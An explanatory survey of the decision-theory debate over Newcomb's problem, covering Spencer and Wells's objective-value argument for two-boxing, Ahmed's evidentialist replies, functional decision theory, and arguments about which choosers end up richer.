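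The blog post *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the step from "she ought to block A" to "she ought to block a shaft". It also points out that the case depends on an act the rescuer can carry out in several ways, some ideal and some disastrous. This suggests that the case does not undermine Objective Guidance, which is about the agent's specific options. Taking both boxes is a specific option in Newcomb's problem, unlike blocking a shaft in the rescuer's case, and the agent knows it is the better option whatever the opaque box holds.

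Disputing the account of guidance doesn't help the one-boxer much either. Spencer and Wells say that on every plausible account, actual value can guide an agent in Newcomb's problem. This is slightly overstated, since on the usual view they describe, actual value can never guide anyone. But a defender of that view can hardly deny that the agent can be guided by her belief that two-boxing has the higher actual value, and the argument could start from that belief instead.

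A one-boxer could also deny that there is an objective ought, or accept that there is one but deny that it consists in maximizing any quantity. Spencer and Wells think both replies give up the consequentialist view both sides share, that what an agent ought to do depends on the value of the results. They therefore expect the one-boxer to argue that an agent objectively ought to maximize some quantity other than actual value.

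There is a reason to think that the objective ought depends on actual value. Schwarz observes in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* that when people discuss the objective ought, they naturally ask which act *would* lead to the best outcome, given all the facts. Those facts include what is in the opaque box.

### Ahmed's alternative to actual value

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and one-boxing, suggested to Spencer and Wells an alternative to actual value that they call e-actual value. It is easiest to understand alongside a definition of actual value in the same form. This definition divides the possibilities as finely as one can into states that the agent knows her choice doesn't affect. An option's actual value is the evidential expected value it would have for her if she were told which of these states is the true one.

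E-actual value instead uses states about which her choice gives no evidence. A state T qualifies if it is compatible with every option and C(T | A) = C(T) for every option A. An option's e-actual value is its evidential expected value after she learns which state in the finest division of this kind is true.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so she doesn't learn whether the million is there. But if the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, neither choice is evidence about whether the prediction is correct, so she does learn that. If the prediction is correct, one-boxing has an e-actual value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing has one of $1,000. If it is wrong, one-boxing has an e-actual value of $0 and two-boxing has one of $1,001,000. Since the prediction is almost always correct, one-boxing is almost always the objectively better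 option by this measure.

The proposal fits EDT well. Write EEV(A | T) for the evidential expected value of A after the agent learns T. Since her choice is no evidence about T:

EEV(A) = Σ C(T) × EEV(A | T)

The sum runs over the states, so evidential expected value is the average e-actual value an agent should expect, just as causal expected value is the average actual value they should expect.

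Spencer and Wells object that e-actual value gives the wrong answer about what is objectively best. Suppose that in the Frustrater, box A holds $100, box B is empty and the envelope holds $40. It seems obvious that the agent objectively ought to take box A. But e-actual value leaves out what the boxes hold, because her choice is evidence about their contents. She expects any box she takes to be empty, so each box has an e-actual value close to zero and the envelope comes out best.

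They make a similar point with Boxes like Miners, where the $10 is in the right-hand box. If the agent thinks her guesses are no better than chance, the right-hand box has the highest e-actual value, $10. Suppose instead she thinks she is slightly intuitive, so that taking an outside box makes her 51% confident that the money is in it. Her choice is then evidence about where the money is, and the e-actual value of the right-hand box falls to $5.10, below that of the $9 box. It is strange that such a small change in her confidence should alter what she ought to do given all the facts.

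An evidentialist doesn't have to find these verdicts absurd. She could say that box A seems appealing because we ask what the agent would have got by taking it, which is the causal question she thinks decision theory should avoid. But if the agent looked inside and saw the $100, EDT would recommend box A too. So the evidentialist would have to explain why a fact that would decide the matter for anyone who knew it doesn't count towards what is objectively best, and she might do better to give up the idea of objective value instead.

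### Whether EDT leaves room for objective value

In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that evidentialists have to deny that options have objective values. If options have objective values, they say, then an agent who is certain that an option uniquely maximizes objective value should always be permitted to choose it, but EDT sometimes forbids this.

*Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* considers three arguments for this conclusion, one from Newcomb's problem, one from "Expectationism", and one from what the paper calls Newcombizability. Ahmed and Spencer judge that only the last succeeds.

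The simplest argument against EDT from Newcomb's problem would be that the agent is certain that two-boxing maximizes objective value, while EDT forbids two-boxing. This assumes that objective value is actual value, or at least ranks the two options the same way, which a supporter of e-actual value denies. If Expectationism is the idea that a rational agent maximizes expected objective value, an evidentialist can accept it, because evidential expected value is also an expectation of actual value, calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses the option.

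To Newcombize a quantity is to describe a decision in which the agent is certain that one option has more of it than any other, but choosing that option is such bad news that EDT forbids it. Newcomb's problem does this to actual value. If every candidate quantity can be Newcombized, the evidentialist can't escape the argument by choosing a different one.

E-actual value does not seem to be Newcombizable. If an agent is certain that an option has the highest e-actual value, that option does best in every state she considers possible. By the formula above, it also has the highest evidential expected value, so EDT recommends it. So if Ahmed and Spencer are right that objective value is *always* Newcombizable, e-actual value isn't objective value. That would make sense, since e-actual value depends heavily on the agent's own credences.

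Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to do with their result. Spencer is inclined to give up EDT and Ahmed to give up objective values, but they don't take a side in the paper. Schwarz reports that Ahmed thinks there is no objective rightness. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed still advises thinking about what one's decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

The failure of the argument from Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the Objective Argument. Anyone who accepts the guiding rule of actual value still has to take both boxes. But Spencer and Wells had called it obvious that two-boxing is objectively required. If everyone had to grant this, Newcomb's problem alone would probably show that EDT conflicts with objective values, and Spencer now agrees that the problem alone doesn't show this. The Objective Argument is therefore unlikely to persuade an evidentialist who doesn't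 already accept that actual value is what matters objectively. The argument from Newcombizability is a stronger challenge to her, but it doesn't show that she should take both boxes, because someone who abandons EDT might still have another reason to take one.

### The better-informed friend

An evidentialist who gives up objective values still has to deal with a simpler argument for two-boxing. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever the friend saw there. The agent knows this without asking, so the argument concludes that she should take both.

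Ahmed attacked this argument in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, discusses an adapted version of Ahmed's example. A soldier can spend her money on armour, which would greatly improve her chances in tomorrow's battle, or on drink. She obviously ought to buy the armour. Suppose a time traveller then tells her whether she will survive. The armour is a waste of money if she will die, and she doesn't need it if she will live. A better-informed adviser would therefore recommend the drink in either case, but she would be wrong to follow that advice before learning whether she will survive.

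Schwarz doubts that the soldier should buy the drink even after hearing the news. Suppose she learns that she will die and decides against the armour. She should then think it likely that she will die in an attack the armour would have stopped, which makes her decision look like a mistake. If she learns that she will live and expects to buy the armour, she should think that the armour may well be what saves her. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example won't persuade anyone who isn't already a one-boxer.

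Even if Ahmed is right about the soldier, the example doesn't count against P1. The time traveller reveals only whether the soldier survives, and that may depend on whether she buys the armour. If the armour would save her life, buying it has the higher actual value. She therefore doesn't know that buying the drink is objectively best, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem does know that two-boxing has the higher actual value.

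Schwarz also explains why an evidentialist might find objective rightness unintelligible. An agent who knew all the facts would know what she was going to choose, and the probabilities conditional on her choosing anything else might be undefined. But the friend only needs to know what is in the box, and Schwarz thinks evidentialists still owe an explanation of why the agent should ignore advice that she knows her friend would give.

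### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed also argues in his book that two-boxers can't consistently apply their principle to a series of choices. He thinks the best case for two-boxing relies on the principle that an option is irrational if the agent knows that, given her situation, some identifiable alternative would have made her better off. He then states the same principle for sequences of choices and offers a counterexample, Newcomb Insurance. He finds it "completely unmotivated" to accept the principle for single options but not for sequences.

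Adding a compulsory bet to Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. After choosing her boxes, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $1,000 or loses $6,000, and betting that it was wrong wins $3,000 or loses $4,000.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $995,000 | $2,000 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $1,004,000 | −$3,000 |
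| One box, bet "right" | $1,001,000 | −$6,000 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $996,000 | $3,000 |

A two-boxer who expects to take both boxes will take them and then bet that the prediction was right, since the predictor hardly ever makes mistakes. Yet she would have been $1,000 better off, wherever the money was, if she had taken one box and bet that the prediction was wrong.

Spencer and Wells answer that they never needed Ahmed's principle, even for single options. They think it gives the wrong verdict in Unstable Boxes like Miners and in the Semi-Frustrater, while the guiding rule of actual value doesn't apply in either case. For sequences, they think it matters whether the agent makes one choice or several, because this affects which quantities she has stable access to. They agree with CDT if she makes the choices one at a time, and with Ahmed's judgments about his case if she makes a single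 choice among whole sequences.

The example with the bet illustrates the difference. Causal expected value can guide the agent if she chooses the boxes first and expects to take both, but not if she must pick one of the four rows in advance. In the first situation, two-boxing has the higher causal expected value, and it still does when she supposes that she two-boxes. In the second, whichever row she supposes she will pick, another looks better.

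## Functional decision theory and the argument from who ends up richer

Some one-boxers reject EDT as well as CDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend one-boxing with a theory of their own, mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Spencer and Wells answer such arguments by saying that one-boxers are richer only because they had more money in front of them, a reply that goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). Wells has since tried to turn the argument about wealth against EDT.

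### What FDT tells an agent to do

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too, because both compute the same function. If the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, the prediction and the choice are related in the same way. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it.

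In slightly simplified notation, the two theories tell her to choose the option a that maximizes the following:

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, E is its expectation, and x is what the agent has observed. The operation "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. CDT applies it to the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's procedure, which changes the act and the prediction together. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, FDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

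EDT gives the same figures here as FDT, but the two theories differ on the smoking lesion, a case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT, in its simplest form, recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion and so of getting cancer. FDT permits smoking, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

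If the predictors work by modelling the agent, FDT also recommends the choices that Spencer and Wells defend in their own examples, the envelope in the Frustrater and the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater. A supporter of FDT can therefore accept their case against the old dominance principle and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

FDT has a serious gap. An agent who follows it must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By the usual mathematical reasoning, the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

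In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that a predictor needn't model the agent at all. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, for example, the predictor could just ask where the agent is from. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing. Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, replied in the comments that two-boxing might be the right advice against such a crude predictor. The Objective Argument doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

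### Why one-boxers are richer

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by "utility achieved", the average utility an agent would get if she faced a dilemma repeatedly. By this measure, one-boxing easily beats two-boxing. The argument takes its name from Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), although Lewis was a two-boxer.

Two-boxers reply that they had less to choose from. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz illustrates this with smaller sums: one-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, and two-boxers between $0 and $10. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue grows rich only because of the observer's policy, and would have been $1,000 a month richer by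 taking both boxes. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. In the Semi-Frustrater, by contrast, everyone has the same $105 on offer.

Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair in a way that Bluecomb isn't. Nobody chooses her eye colour, but an agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem just by predictably taking one box. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, though they can't yet define fairness precisely.

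But a problem can be fair in this sense without giving everyone the same opportunities. Someone facing an empty box can't get the million, whatever she does now. Yudkowsky and Soares count the million as within her reach because if her decision procedure had produced a different output, the prediction would have been different too. Two-boxers deny that this is the right comparison, so MacAskill thinks the argument begs the question. Schwarz notes that the ranking depends on the measure, because among agents who can see the same full box, or the same empty one, those who follow CDT leave with more.

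### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Wells still thinks wealth can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. He designed Newcomb Coin Toss to meet that condition. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Either way, she gets the cheque or has to pay the invoice. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor predicts whether she will buy it and sets a light as follows.

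| | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted she would take it free | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| Predicted she would buy it | Coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Buying the box looks pointless, and before the agent sees the light, EDT also recommends against it, because taking the box free is worth $1,000 on average and buying it is worth −$2,000.

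Seeing the light changes EDT's advice from taking the box free to buying it, whether the light is on or off. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the agent buys the box, the predictor must have foreseen it, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the invoice, and she can expect to gain about $2,667. If the light is off, she can expect to lose about $3,667 if she buys the box and is certain to lose $4,000 if she takes it free. An evidentialist who foresees this pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average, whereas a causalist looks, takes the box free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

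An evidentialist might say that she only needs to be able to commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that causalists in this problem can't commit in advance either, and they still do better.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the evidentialist and the causalist start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that this complaint would also undermine the original argument for one-boxing, since a two-boxer expects the opaque box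 to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full.

Ahmed has also used Frankfurt cases to attack the appeal to opportunity. In a typical case, someone stands ready to make an agent act in a certain way but never has to, because she does it unprompted. The usual claim is that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get more. A two-boxer who rejects the claim can still use that defence.

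Weatherson offers an example that avoids Ahmed's complaint about evidence. Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who has reliably predicted Chooser's plan but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Chooser's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
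| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says Up after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says Down because she expects Demon to have foreseen this and to guess tails, which gets her 44. If she said Up, Demon would guess at random and she would average 34. But her plan lets Demon work out from her announcement how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. Someone who follows Gallow's version of CDT says Up both times and averages 127.

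Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use the argument from riches, not that Gallow is right. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, the evidentialist would end up richer, yet that payoff is irrelevant to the choice after tails, which is the only choice the theories disagree about.

He leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can use it. Neither example seems to count against them, since FDT recommends the plan that leaves people richer in both. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the best plan is never to buy, because the distributor's coin determines the contents and buying always costs $3,000. In Weatherson's game, saying Up both times has the highest average payoff of the four possible plans.

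### A morally perfect agent

The literature on FDT seldom cites *Why Take Both Boxes?*. Yudkowsky and Soares don't cite it, and neither does MacAskill. The most direct link is a 2018 blog post by Schwarz, who credits Spencer and Wells with inspiring its main example. In that example, an agent wants exactly what is morally best and faces Newcomb's problem with units of moral value in place of dollars. She knows that taking both boxes would bring about the better result, so according to objective consequentialism she ought to take both. Yet under EDT, taking both would be irrational.

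Schwarz grants that this isn't a contradiction, but thinks a decision theory shouldn't imply that a morally perfect agent is irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do. He applies the point to other theories that recommend one-boxing, including timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT.

Schwarz had first considered an agent who knows exactly what each option would bring about. This case is a problem for FDT, as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows, but not for EDT, which implies that she should choose the option with the best result.

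### When the agent can see what is in the boxes

In this version, the predictor put the million in the second box if and only if she expected that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full. Under CDT and EDT, the agent should take both boxes and get $1,001,000, but under FDT, the agent should leave the $1,000 and take only the $1,000,000.

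An agent who follows FDT considers what her decision procedure should output when she sees two full boxes, without using what she sees to rule out the possibility that the second box is empty. The predictor probably filled that box if the output is one-boxing and probably left it empty if the output is two-boxing. With a 99% reliable predictor, and assuming that she would take both boxes if the second were empty, the expected value is $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

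Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think she should pay, even though she is already safe by then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so anyone who would pay the driver should also take only one box.

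MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each option would give her should choose the option with the most utility. In his main example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left after predicting that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never face another prediction.

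CDT and EDT recommend that she take Right, but FDT recommends Left, because an agent disposed to take Left would almost certainly have found no bomb there and saved $100. At these odds, FDT would recommend Right only if burning to death were worse for her than losing about 10²⁶ dollars.

Guaranteed Payoffs resembles the guiding rule of actual value, and comparing them shows how FDT bears on Spencer and Wells's argument. The comparison is inferred from the two principles, and neither MacAskill nor Spencer and Wells make it. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the agent is certain of every payoff, which she isn't in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The guiding rule still applies there because it requires only that she stably know which option is best. Both principles apply when she can see what the boxes contain. If she then supposes that she takes both full boxes, she must conclude that the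 predictor made a rare mistake, but she still knows that the two boxes together hold more than one alone.

| | Guiding rule | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Both boxes transparent and full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Left |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

When a predictor models the agent, FDT conflicts with the rule in more cases than EDT does, because FDT still conflicts with it after the agent has seen what the boxes contain. An evidentialist can say that two-boxers are wrong to act on a comparison between boxes they can't see into, but a supporter of FDT has to reject the comparison even when the agent can see into them. The smoking lesion is an exception, since there simple EDT, not FDT, breaks the rule.

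### Judging policies instead of acts

Demski replies to Bomb that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. By those probabilities, taking Left is an excellent policy. An agent who complains on finding the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and calls it a bad bet. Demski adds that whoever describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents end up in it, and the description of Bomb implies that agents who would take Left almost never end up in it.

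MacAskill had seen a version of this reply before publishing and answered that earlier probabilities are a poor standard. Suppose an agent once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus. She should choose hummus. Demski responds that the best policy takes account of what she learns, so it tells her to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. That resolves the sandwich example, but it doesn't explain why someone who sees a bomb should follow a policy that was advantageous only because a bomb was unlikely.

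MacAskill's more general objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares usually assess procedures, while CDT and EDT assess acts. The best procedure to have can lead to a bad act, just as a generally useful rule can be wrong in a particular case. Demski thinks the two assessments should agree, with the best procedure following the best policy and the best policy recommending the best act. He points out that CDT and EDT would often recommend adopting a different procedure for future problems, whereas FDT would recommend keeping FDT. Spencer and Wells's rule is about acts, so an agent can accept it and still wish she had a different disposition.

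How the predictor in Bomb works could matter to their rule. If it simulated an agent who sees a bomb, the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. Taking Left might then save the real person $100, so she would no longer know that Right is better. But as one commenter on MacAskill's critique observed, this matters only if she cares about the real person. If she is selfish, her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and taking Left kills her if she is real.

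A supporter of FDT could instead propose another account of objective value, as Ahmed does with e-actual value. The natural candidate is that an option's objective value is the value of what would follow if the agent's procedure output that option, though this is again an inference and not a proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor makes no mistake, this value is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so on this account the agent objectively ought to take one.

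The proposal has the same problem as e-actual value when box A in the Frustrater holds the $100. If the agent's procedure selected A, the predictor would have put the money in B, and if it selected B, the money would be in A. The proposal therefore assigns both boxes a value of zero and again ranks the envelope as objectively best.

An August 2025 defence of FDT attributed many of the critiques to confusion about Newcomb-like problems. In June 2026 a critic described a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit. FDT seems to recommend that someone who has been awake for thirty years cut off the leg.

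A proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's recommendations but treats them as a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational choice. On this view, an agent should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. When she later leaves the $1,000 behind, she is keeping that commitment, and nobody has to claim that the act is rational in itself.

MacAskill and Schwarz also distinguish the question of which act is rational from that of which procedure to build into an AI or other agent. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and to depend on the agent's circumstances and computing power.

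If FDT is a theory of commitment, it need not conflict with the guiding rule of actual value. Before the prediction, an agent may have good reason to make herself a one-boxer. If her commitment removes the option of taking both boxes, she no longer faces Newcomb's problem. But if she can still take both, the guiding rule requires her to break the commitment.
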